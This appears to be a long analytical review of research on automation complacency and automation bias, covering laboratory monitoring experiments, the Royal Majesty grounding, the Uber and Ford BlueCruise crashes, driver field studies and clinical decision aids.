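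BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of NASA's records of anomalies on uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010. The study found that NASA was better at recognizing near misses when its leaders emphasized safety and the significance of the project. This emphasis may not have caused the improvement, because leaders probably talk most about safety after an accident, when everyone is more alert anyway.

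The airline industry is a demanding test because it collects reports of near misses so thoroughly. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied American commercial airlines in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016). According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), airlines became safer after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but near misses led to changes only when there were obvious signs of major risk. Madsen worried that near misses that seem benign "might be slipping through the cracks".

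Airlines may have been right to ignore some of these events. The official definition, quoted in Georgetown University's account of the study, includes any occurrence that "could have affected the safety of operation", which covers far more than disasters avoided by luck. To show that airlines learned too little, researchers would need to know which of the benign-looking events tend to precede accidents.

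In *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016), Madsen advises airlines, in effect, to look for normalization of deviance among events that have become common. An airline could start by comparing its current list of reportable events with an old one and asking what evidence justified each removal.

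## Laboratory experiments on watching reliable automation

Airlines and offices rarely know how many of their automation's errors people have missed. In a laboratory, researchers decide in advance when the automation will fail, so they can count the failures that people catch and compare that number with the number caught by people who do the same job by hand.

### The gauge experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the best-known experiment of this kind. People flew a simple simulated aircraft on a personal computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target in the center of a window and pumped fuel between tanks to hold the main tanks at a set level. Automation monitored four gauges for faults.

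Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe the procedure in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of the gauges shifted away from the middle of its scale. Usually a red light came on and the automation corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. After that the fault cleared by itself, so someone who missed it probably never knew.

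Twenty-four adults took part. For half of them, the automation's reliability stayed constant, at either 14 of every 16 faults caught (87.5%) or 9 of every 16 (56%). For the other half, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Reliability averaged about 72% in both halves. People with variable reliability caught 82% of the faults the automation missed, and people with constant reliability caught 33%.

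In a second experiment, watching the gauges was the only job, and people caught nearly every failure whether or not reliability was constant. Laziness or blind trust should have caused misses there too, so it is more likely that people with three jobs shifted attention from the one that seemed under control to the other two. If so, the bookkeeper who misses wrong amounts in a busy week might catch them all with nothing else to do.

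Another experiment in Parasuraman and colleagues' 1992 report supports this explanation. Automating one of the three jobs helped people with the other two, at least until practice made the help unnecessary. But in the gauge experiment, people whose automation had constant reliability did not track the target significantly better than people whose automation had variable reliability. They should have if they were giving the target more attention. Extra attention may have stopped improving their tracking, but it is hard to tell without a record of where they looked.

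The researchers explained why constant reliability mattered with a theory borrowed from the psychologist Ellen Langer. She held that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it and stop revising that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. On this theory, automation whose reliability changes every ten minutes gives people a reason to keep revising their view.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of clean records than people often assume. Both groups had been good at spotting faults when they practiced by hand. Once the automation was on, the detection rate soon rose above 80% for people whose automation varied in reliability, but stayed low for people whose automation had constant reliability. The gap grew mainly because the first group improved, so the experiment does not show people gradually relaxing as successes accumulate. The instructions may also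 have contributed, because the researchers told people that the gauges would be automated and to focus on the other two jobs, although they also told them to watch for failures.

The level of reliability made no significant difference either. People whose automation failed seven times every ten minutes, which is far from a clean record, did about as badly as people whose automation failed twice. But with only about six people at each level, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The automation also seemed more reliable to participants than it was. To someone who noticed a third of the failures, automation that was 56% reliable would have seemed about 80% reliable, and automation that was 87.5% reliable would have seemed about 95% reliable.

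In a larger replication, Singh, Tiwari and Singh did find that the level of reliability mattered. They gave 120 non-pilots a similar simulated flight with automation of low, moderate or high reliability, and participants were more complacent when reliability was constant and high.

### An early null result

Four years before the gauge experiment, Thackray and Touchstone of the Federal Aviation Administration looked for complacency and mostly failed to find it. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (1989), they had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to spot any two at the same altitude on the same path. Half the students had a computer aid that flagged such pairs. The researchers warned them that it would miss a few, and it missed two of 24, one about 15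 minutes into the session and one near the end.

Students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 pairs that it missed (two for each of 20 students), and students without the aid caught 36 of the same 40. Thackray and Touchstone had predicted that the aid would make people worse at catching such pairs, especially late in the session, but reported that the results did not support their prediction.

The response times tell a less reassuring story:

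| | First pair the aid missed | Second pair the aid missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to notice, with the aid | 28.2 seconds | 26.0 seconds |
| Average time to notice, without the aid | 14.1 seconds | 23.9 seconds |
| Students who noticed, with the aid | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Students who noticed, without the aid | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

Students with the aid took twice as long to notice the first pair, a statistically significant difference. The gap had almost disappeared by the end, but only because the students working by hand had slowed down. Both groups also reported being much more tired and bored after two hours. This looks like the ordinary decline in performance over a long watch, which happens with or without automation.

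The students had 90 seconds to notice each pair, so a delay of 14 seconds didn't make them miss any. In the gauge experiment, anyone who took more than ten seconds missed the failure. Whether slow responses count as misses therefore depends partly on the deadline the researcher chooses. The deadline probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two experiments, because people who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly every failure.

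Thackray and Touchstone suggested that the students kept up their effort because they took their role as a backup seriously. Later researchers have put more weight on the students having no job other than watching the radar. The sample was also too small to give strong evidence that the aid did no harm. The result for the late failure, 15 out of 20 against 16 out of 20, is compatible with a true gap of about 30 percentage points.

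### When automation fails only once

The automation in the gauge experiment was not very reliable, since it failed at least 12 times an hour. Later experiments used only one failure or very few.

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had people monitor automation that failed once in a 30-minute session, either near the start or near the end. People did worse when monitoring was one of several jobs, and fewer people caught the failure when it came late. The late-failure result fits better with the idea that a clean record makes people relax. But people who met a late failure had also been watching for longer, and Molloy and Parasuraman described the decline as a vigilance effect.

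Bailey and Scerbo (2007) ran two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. The participants also had to catch a single automation failure over three sessions. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, people did worse when the automation was more reliable and when the displays were more complex.

Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, used even more reliable automation. For 40 minutes, 73 people monitored three automated search feeds that worked perfectly except for one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% caught the miss, while 67% caught the false alarm. A false alarm is easier to catch because the automation draws attention to it, whereas a person has to find a miss unprompted. Everyone had the automation, so it isn't clear how many people would have found the missed target without it.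 Some may have overlooked it because it was hard to see.

More troublingly, people who missed the failures trusted the automation more afterwards, because as far as they could tell it had made no errors. Those who caught the failures trusted it less, as they should.

Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, separated the effect of people's expectations from the effect of their experience. Participants did a simulated air traffic control task in which automation found and resolved all but one of the conflicts between aircraft. The researchers' instructions led people to expect either high or low reliability at the time of the miss. Trust grew during the failure-free period, and more people caught the failure when they expected low reliability. The automation behaved the same way in both cases, so the difference came from their expectations.

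This is some of the best evidence that expectation itself affects monitoring. It also suggests that people are selective about when they stop watching, since they watched better when given a reason to. As in the gauge experiment, though, people did no better on the tasks they still did by hand, even though they reported a lower workload. They also felt less engaged.

### Experts and eye movements

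Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in their review that experts as well as novices are susceptible to watching automation badly, and that simple practice doesn't solve the problem. Pilots who did the simulated flight task showed much the same weakness as novices. A lack of training and stakes might still contribute to students' poor monitoring in a two-hour experiment.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested air traffic controllers on a task close to their real job, with an aid that predicted conflicts. The aid helped when it worked. When it missed a conflict, the controllers were less likely to notice it than when they worked without the aid, despite their experience. Those who failed to notice had looked at the radar display less often.

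Foroughi and colleagues also used eye tracking to compare people who caught failures with people who didn't. Those who caught them looked at the center feed for longer and returned to it more often. Part of this difference could be a result of catching the failure, since people look longer at something once they notice it is odd.

The link between looking and stated trust is less consistent. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, combined three experiments and distinguished three kinds of trust. People with more trust in the automation's performance looked at it less often, but there was no such relationship for trust in how it worked or in its purpose. The answer to a general question such as "do you trust this system?" may therefore be a poor guide to whether someone is watching it.

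Even a clear correlation between trusting automation and looking at it less would not show which came first. Trust may lead people to look less, but people who look less also see fewer failures and so have less reason to lose trust. The results on near-perfect automation suggest that this second effect is real.

A larger meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments on a related factor, how much of a job is automated. More automation generally improved routine performance but worsened performance when the automation failed. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find this trade-off among licensed nuclear plant operators in a realistic simulator. The air traffic controller results show that trained people can be affected, but the nuclear results are a good reason not to assume that every laboratory effect carries over to skilled teams in complex workplaces.

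### Is the first failure special?

The first-failure effect is plausible because a person has seen the automation only succeed until it first fails, and afterwards knows that it can fail. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, the effect appeared in some experiments but not in others.

Whether Thackray and Touchstone's results fit the effect depends on the measure. Compared with students working by hand, students with the aid were slow to notice its first failure but not its second, as the effect predicts. But all 20 students with the aid noticed the first failure and five missed the second, the reverse of what the effect predicts. Tiredness probably explains the late misses, since four of the students without the aid missed the same events.

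One failure is evidently not always enough to make someone watch automation properly. In the gauge experiment, people whose automation had constant reliability had dozens of chances to learn from failures and still caught few. When the researchers turned the automation off for the last 20 minutes, these people improved but did not catch up with those whose automation had varied in reliability.

People can learn from a failure only if they notice it. Someone who misses the first failure still thinks the automation has never failed when the second one comes. Looking for a change after the first *noticed* failure would make more sense, but people who notice failures may simply be better watchers, so comparing them with everyone else is not a fair test. Experiments with a single failure can't show whether noticing it changes how people watch either, because they measure how many people miss a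 first failure but have no later one to compare it with.

### Laboratory failures are too common

Automation that laboratory studies count as fairly reliable still fails far more often than most automation in service. For example, in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) gave 96 people automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Even 95% reliability means one error in every twenty decisions, which is too many for an autopilot to stay in use for long.

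This probably means laboratory studies underestimate how often people miss failures. Several of the experiments found worse detection at higher reliability, and real overseers may wait months or years for a failure instead of minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could limit how well a person and automation together cope with a total failure of the automation, even when the automation is between 99% and 100% reliable. However, real overseers usually have more training and more to lose, and some have alarms or colleagues to help them.

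But a lower detection rate does not necessarily make the whole system less safe. Suppose the 33% figure applies to people whose automation caught 14 of every 16 faults. They would have caught about 0.7 of the remaining two, bringing the combined detection rate to 92%. With variable reliability, the combined rate was about 95%. The combined rates differed by only three percentage points, even though the human rates differed by 49, because the automation caught most of the faults.

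Poor monitoring does much more damage when the automation stops working altogether, as when the researchers turned it off and the person became responsible for all 16 faults. Someone choosing automation should therefore consider total failure as well as the average number of errors that get through. Rare failures also make it harder to say that people are wrong to watch less, because each look is less likely to find anything.

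### Can missing failures be rational?

Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued that missed failures don't prove complacency. Someone monitoring several instruments can't look at all of them at once, so even the best schedule of glances will miss some brief events. To prove complacency, a researcher has to show that the person looked less often than the best schedule required. Moray later called monitoring at the right rate "eutactic", to distinguish it from monitoring too little (complacent) or too much (skeptical).

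This is a serious problem under the definition some researchers use. Singh and colleagues define complacency as an inability to detect an automation malfunction, so even an ideal watcher who missed one would count as complacent.

A simplified version of the gauge task shows what Moray and Inagaki were asking for. Suppose people glance at the gauges every T seconds, and one glance is enough to spot a fault. Each fault lasts ten seconds, so if T is ten or more, the chance of catching it is 10/T. Catching 82% of failures would take a glance about every 12 seconds, and catching 33% about every 30. The group that caught fewer failures behaved as if it looked less often, but the experiment doesn't show which group was closer to the right rate.

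To work that out, we need to know what a glance costs and what catching a failure is worth. Call these c and V, and suppose the automation fails N times in ten minutes. Looking every T seconds then takes 600/T glances and catches N × 10/T failures, so

net benefit = (10 × N × V − 600 × c) / T.

If the part in brackets is positive, the best strategy is to look every ten seconds, which is the highest useful rate, and if it is negative, the best strategy is not to look at all. With two failures every ten minutes, looking makes sense if the benefit of catching one is greater than the harm 30 glances do to the main task. With seven failures, the benefit only has to exceed the harm from about nine glances. Aiming for 33% never makes sense in this simple model. For a real pilot, each extra glance away from the main task probably does more harm than the last, which could make an intermediate rate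 sensible.

The researchers never told participants how much a missed fault mattered compared with a drifting target. During practice they asked participants to give all three tasks equal attention, and once the gauges were automated, they asked them to focus on the other two. Nobody can calculate from those instructions how often participants should have checked the gauges. Participants missed 67% of the failures, but we can't say how much of that was a mistake.

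The model also shows why failure rates matter so much. If the automation failed once in 1,000 hours, catching that failure would have to be worth the effort of 360,000 glances to justify looking every ten seconds. Looking that often could be reasonable for an airliner, but not for most office software. The same threshold applies to checking anything with a clean record, and here the check is a glance.

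Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, developed a more detailed model that assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a simulated flight. They found that the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Similarly, in the simplified model, if catching a failure is worth more than 30 glances, the best strategy is to look every ten seconds, whether there are two failures or seven.

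Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to data from an earlier experiment and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored it less efficiently than the other participants. This counts against the idea that the group had found the best strategy. However, the group became more efficient over time, while complacent people should get worse as they get used to reliable automation. Bagheri and Jamieson therefore concluded that complacency did not explain the group's poor performance.

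Their conclusion depends on what complacency means. If it means a growing tendency to neglect automation that has worked well, improvement over time is strong evidence against it. If it only means monitoring less well than the task requires, people can be complacent even while they improve. Parasuraman and Manzey define it in the second sense, but the usual warning about clean records relies on the first.

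An experiment by Duley and colleagues (1997) provides another reply to Moray and Inagaki. They superimposed the gauges on the tracking display, so people no longer had to look away from one job to do the other. People still missed failures, so how often someone looks at a gauge cannot be the whole explanation. A defender of rational monitoring could fairly answer that attention is limited even when people are looking in the right place, and that they may sensibly give most of it to the tracking. But this makes the theory much harder to test, because an eye tracker can record a glance but not how carefully someone was paying attention.

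Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) measured monitoring directly instead of inferring it from missed failures. In their simulated control room, an automated aid diagnosed faults, and the researchers compared the readings needed to confirm each diagnosis with the readings participants opened. Participants checked too little to verify the aid's advice, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least.

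This measure is clearly better than counting misses, because it can identify a poor check even when the aid happens to be right. It still doesn't fully answer Moray and Inagaki, since a person who verifies every diagnosis of an excellent aid may be wasting time. Being certain can require much more checking than is worthwhile. For a potentially disastrous decision, all of that checking may be worthwhile, and then the experiment is good evidence of complacency.

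### The folk-model critique

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, raised a more fundamental objection. They used automation-induced complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday explanation that researchers treat as scientific. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. They also considered folk models impossible to refute and too easily applied to situations they were never meant for.

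In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended three related concepts that critics had attacked in the same way: trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you). They argued that researchers can define these concepts in measurable terms and have studied them in many experiments.

Ideas about complacency can be refuted, at least in the laboratory, despite the claim that they can't be. Thackray and Touchstone tested a prediction and reported that it had failed. Researchers then proposed that complacency requires competing tasks, which could have been just an excuse for the failure. But Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested that proposal by removing the other tasks, and the effect disappeared, as expected if the proposal was right.

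The criticism applies much more strongly to accident reports. An investigator may infer from a missed warning that a pilot was complacent, then cite complacency as the reason the pilot missed it. This reasoning is circular, and experiments on students cannot fix it. Finding an effect in the laboratory also does not show that it caused a particular accident.

Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to what people do. Parasuraman and Manzey's definition, which leaves out the feeling of self-satisfaction, largely meets that aim, so the two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. They still differ over whether "complacency", a word that implies blame, is useful for behavior that may be a reasonable way to divide attention.

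### What remains undecided

The experiments support the claim that people with other work to do often miss the failures of reliable automation. They provide much weaker evidence that a growing record of success causes this. In most of them, people who had seen more successes had also been watching for longer, so boredom or tiredness could explain some of the decline in performance. Bowden and colleagues showed that expectations matter, but they changed those expectations with instructions, not with a longer record of success.

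Researchers could separate these explanations by having everyone watch for an hour before the first failure, but varying the number of successful actions they see in that hour from ten to several hundred. A comparison group could do the same job by hand. If participants also knew the exact penalty for each missed failure and each lapse in their other work, researchers could calculate the best rate of checking and see how far people fell short of it.

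Watching automation work for an hour may have little in common with watching it work for ten years. Thackray and Touchstone thought definitive answers might require long field studies in which researchers deliberately introduced occasional failures into realistic work.

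## Overseers of automation on ships, in cars and in clinics

Nobody deliberately causes failures in a working cruise ship's navigation system, so most evidence about what its officers miss comes from accidents. On the night of June 10, 1995, the Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people aboard. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. In its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the grounding to a loose cable.

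The cable between the ship's GPS receiver and its antenna came loose about 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda for Boston. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and compass heading and ignores wind and current. The autopilot could not detect the change, so it kept steering by the estimates. When the ship ran aground, it was about 17 nautical miles west of where its officers thought it was.

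The NTSB puts the time that the crew failed to notice at more than 34 hours, which is roughly the whole voyage. Counting from the loss of the signal, it was about 33 and a half hours. The officers had many ways to discover the error:

| Cross-check | What it could have told them | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Small letters on the GPS screen | The receiver had no satellite position | Officers copied coordinates off the screen without noticing the letters |
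| Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system | The ship's true position | Officers treated it as a backup in case GPS failed |
| Depth alarm | The water was too shallow, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding | The alarm was still on its harbor setting of zero |
| First buoy of the traffic lane | The ship was not in the lane | The chief officer probably mistook another buoy on radar for it |
| Second buoy | The ship was not in the lane | The second officer did not see it but told the captain he had |
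| Lookouts | There were unexpected lights to the side and discolored water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing |

Two other checks looked independent but shared data with the GPS. The captain had his officers plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS. An alarm also compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the GPS was using dead reckoning too, with the same speed and compass data, the two positions always agreed and the alarm never sounded.

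The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 5 and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. If the ship had drifted at a steady rate, the gap would have been about 14 miles by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

The NTSB also suggested that the officers may have thought a second source unnecessary because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. This is plausible, although the GPS had lost its signal before, usually for a few minutes. Each time the map jumped about, and the alarm usually sounded. The officers had therefore learned to expect GPS failures to be brief and to set off the alarm. They came to rely on the alarm instead of checking the receiver's screen, and this failure didn't set it off. The NTSB saw the same pattern in the 1987 Detroit crash, where the pilots apparently relied on a warning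 system instead of checking the flaps.

The second officer, who missed the most warnings, had joined the ship on May 1 and had been standing watch alone for about three weeks. He probably trusted the GPS largely because of his training and his colleagues, not because he had watched it work for years. If so, a long record of reliability can build trust even in people who were not there for most of it.

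The grounding involved both complacency and automation bias. Overlooking the letters on the screen fits complacency. The second officer also reported a buoy he had not seen, which fits automation bias because he explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The autopilot manufacturer's manual had warned of complacency, in which "the navigator loses interest in overseeing a faultlessly functioning system".

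An investigation like this can show in detail how a crew missed a failure, but not how often this happens. Officers on other ships may have skipped the same checks on thousands of voyages without harm, and nobody investigated those voyages, as with the shuttle's tolerated anomalies.

### The operator and the company in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. One operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the NTSB, she looked at her phone on and off throughout the trip and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour. Transport Topics, a trade newspaper, reports that she was about 45 minutes into her shift and that an NTSB engineer said she was suffering from automation complacency. Tiredness from monitoring for a long time is not a good explanation,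 because she was distracted throughout the trip.

Uber had also reduced its oversight. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one some months earlier. Uber could review video of its operators but rarely did. The NTSB told the Senate that Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them.

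These decisions made the operator's inattention more dangerous and harder to discover. A colleague in the next seat would probably have objected to the phone, and a manager who watched the video might have seen the habit before anyone was hurt. Without either, the company had little evidence that its operators were inattentive. Its managers had stopped checking the people who were supposed to check the automation, much as the bookkeeper stops looking at the paper invoices.

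IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's test cars had 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about 18 months. Most were minor rear-end collisions, but one car drove into a post in a bicycle lane, and an operator once had to take control to avoid a head-on collision. Uber had about 40 test cars in Tempe. Even if all 37 incidents happened there, that is less than one per car, so an individual operator could easily have seen none. Uber therefore had far more reason than the operator in the fatal crash to know that the system failed.

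The NTSB blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture", a broader charge than normalization of deviance. Uber lowered a standard when it cut the crew from two to one. But an investigator would also have to show that Uber had come to see one operator as safe because earlier incidents had done little harm before calling this normalization in Vaughan's sense. Uber could have cut the crew to save money or test more cars.

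### Hands-free driving on highways

Ordinary drivers now do a version of the Tempe operator's job. Ford's BlueCruise system steers and controls speed on certain mapped highways while drivers watch the road with their hands off the wheel. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Fords using the system hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 miles per hour without either the driver or the car braking. Three people in the other vehicles died.

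In San Antonio, the driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. During the last five seconds he looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The car classed him as attentive throughout, because it counted a driver as distracted only after he had looked away continuously for more than five seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. In the previous half minute, he had looked away from the road for at least 14 seconds, and the car had warned him twice.

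The Philadelphia driver's eyes pointed forward for the last five seconds, but a photograph from the car's camera showed her holding what looked like a phone near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone, and the system recorded that he was looking at the road.

The NTSB attributed both drivers' inattention partly to overreliance on the automation. The evidence of overreliance is stronger for the San Antonio driver, who was sober and had driven the car nearly 12,000 miles. The Philadelphia driver had an estimated blood alcohol level of about twice the legal limit and was driving about 27 miles per hour over the speed limit in a work zone. People also drive drunk and use phones in cars without automation, so it is hard to say how much the automation contributed to her behavior.

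The San Antonio driver's experience with the car may also have misled him. Above 65 miles per hour, Ford's cruise control does not slow down for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this design so that the car would not brake suddenly for signs and bridges. The owner's manual doesn't mention the limit, and the separate emergency braking system was also unlikely to respond to a stopped car at that speed at night. Thousands of miles in moving traffic would give a driver good evidence that the car can follow other vehicles, but almost no evidence of how it responds to one stopped in the lane.

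Ford did not have a complete record of such crashes either. It learned about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when an employee saw the driver's post on an online forum. Ford's data program for the car did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag deploying. The NTSB concluded that federal data on crashes involving partial automation are probably incomplete. A low count of reported crashes is therefore weak evidence of safety, as is a low count of errors in a reviewer's log, because either count can be low when problems go unnoticed.

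### The same drivers over four weeks

Crash reports cannot show whether drivers become less attentive as they get used to automation, so researchers have to follow the same people over time. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, has done this with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their first study, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), followed ten volunteers who were lent a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed but requires hands on the wheel. Cameras recorded when drivers used electronics or took both hands off the wheel. At first they did so about equally often with and without Pilot Assist. After a month with it, they were more than twice as likely to do so as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip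 as they get used to partial automation*.

The follow-up, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, covered 29 drivers in three groups. Group A's data came from the first study, so only groups B and C were new. The researchers counted eating, grooming and handling objects as distractions, as well as using electronics. The table shows the share of highway driving time that each group spent on these activities:

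| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist in weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B behaved much as the theory of complacency predicts. For two weeks they were more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, and then their distraction more than tripled. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the beginning and changed little.

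The figures for groups A and B rest on very little driving. Group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in the last two weeks, so its 24.7% represents about nine minutes of distraction. One long distraction by a single driver could account for much of that. Group A's increase in overall distraction was not statistically significant, but its increase in driving with both hands off the wheel, from 0.5% to 6.2% of the time, was significant.

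IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) says that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. That is clearly true of group C, but not of groups A and B over the full four weeks. On average, weighted by hours, both were distracted about 11% of the time with Pilot Assist, compared with about 14% for A and 12% for B when driving by hand. There is better evidence that these two groups' initial caution wore off.

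Group C's drivers did more highway driving than the other groups, and their cars had newer software that steered more continuously and gave stronger warnings. Their training emphasized the system's benefits, whereas the other groups' training emphasized its limits. An effect of training would fit the laboratory finding that expectations affect monitoring, but the groups differed in too many ways for the study to show which difference mattered.

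Drivers also chose when to turn on Pilot Assist. They may have used it on easy stretches of road, where eating is less risky, or turned it on because they wanted to eat. In either case, the system would not have caused all of the distraction associated with it.

In an experiment by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023), by contrast, drivers' performance on a reaction task suggested that partial automation increased their mental workload. The foundation took this as a sign that they might be paying more attention to the road. People may supervise automation more carefully in a formal test than in everyday driving. But the Volvo drivers also knew they were being filmed, so being observed does not fully explain the difference.

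None of these field studies included planned failures, so they can show that drivers look away more, but not how many hazards they miss as a result. A driver who eats on an empty highway and puts the food down in heavy traffic may be dividing attention sensibly. But there can be a stopped car in the road even when traffic is light, as in the San Antonio crash.

### Learning to satisfy the reminder

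Many cars remind inattentive drivers to watch the road, and drivers adapt to the reminders too. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation during a month with a Tesla Model 3. Tesla's Autopilot measured attention by detecting slight turns of the steering wheel. If it detected none for a short time, it showed a reminder. If the driver did not respond, it sounded increasingly urgent alarms, and finally stopped the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

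IIHS reports that the volunteers drove a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. In about half the cases, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was apparently not moving it enough. Drivers can easily start to treat warnings that are this frequent, and so often wrong about where their hands are, as a nuisance instead of a reason to look up.

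Between the first and fourth weeks, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the rate at which they escalated fell by 64%. Drivers had learned to respond in time, usually by nudging the wheel. They also spent more time looking away, doing other things and driving with both hands off the wheel around the time of the reminders. A carmaker that counted only escalated warnings would have wrongly concluded that drivers were becoming much more attentive.

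The reminders changed behavior, which suggests that better ones could do more good. But this system responded to a hand movement, and the drivers learned to make that movement. Ford's camera measured something closer to attention, but the San Antonio driver still met its requirement with brief glances. He may not have been trying to fool it, since people normally glance up while reading a map.

Drivers also differed widely, which the averages don't show. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, and three others for the remaining four. A study of 14 volunteers can show that some people learn to work around reminders, but it is too small to reliably estimate how many drivers do.

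### Wrong advice in medicine

Mistakes are easier to measure in medicine, because researchers can use cases whose correct diagnosis they already know. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues studied a program that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Twenty readers examined 60 cases with the program's marks, and 19 others examined the same cases without them. Half the cases contained cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers that the program had missed or marked in the wrong place.

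When the program had left a cancer unmarked, readers with its output caught the cancer 21% of the time, compared with 46% for readers without it. Many readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as evidence that there was nothing to find, which is an example of automation bias.

The result does not show that the program did more harm than good in ordinary screening, where it would miss a smaller share of cancers. Suppose it marks 90 cancers out of 100. A fall in detection from 46% to 21% on the ten unmarked cancers would mean 2.5 more missed cancers. The program would make up for this if its marks raised detection of the other 90 by about three percentage points.

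Language models give reasons for their advice, which may make a wrong answer more persuasive than a missing mark. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others.

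If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 23 percentage points. But the comparison group received correct advice, so some of the gap may come from that group being helped rather than the first group being misled. A third group working without advice would have separated the two effects. The trial does show that 20 hours of training was not enough to make doctors immune to bad advice.

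Neither experiment tested the effect of a long record without failures. The mammogram readers had not watched the program succeed for months before it failed, and the doctors in Pakistan had only six cases. People can evidently defer to an automated aid without first seeing a long run of successes.

### Lost attention and lost skill

Someone who has stopped paying attention can do the job again once they start looking, unless they have also lost the skill. The Royal Majesty's officers knew how to use Loran-C, and the captain realized where the ship was as soon as he had the Loran-C checked, so their problem was mainly inattention. Bainbridge warned of a different problem, that expertise fades without use.

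One way to tell the two apart is to see how people do without the aid. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues did something close to this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025). Four Polish clinics had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy, but doctors still performed some examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

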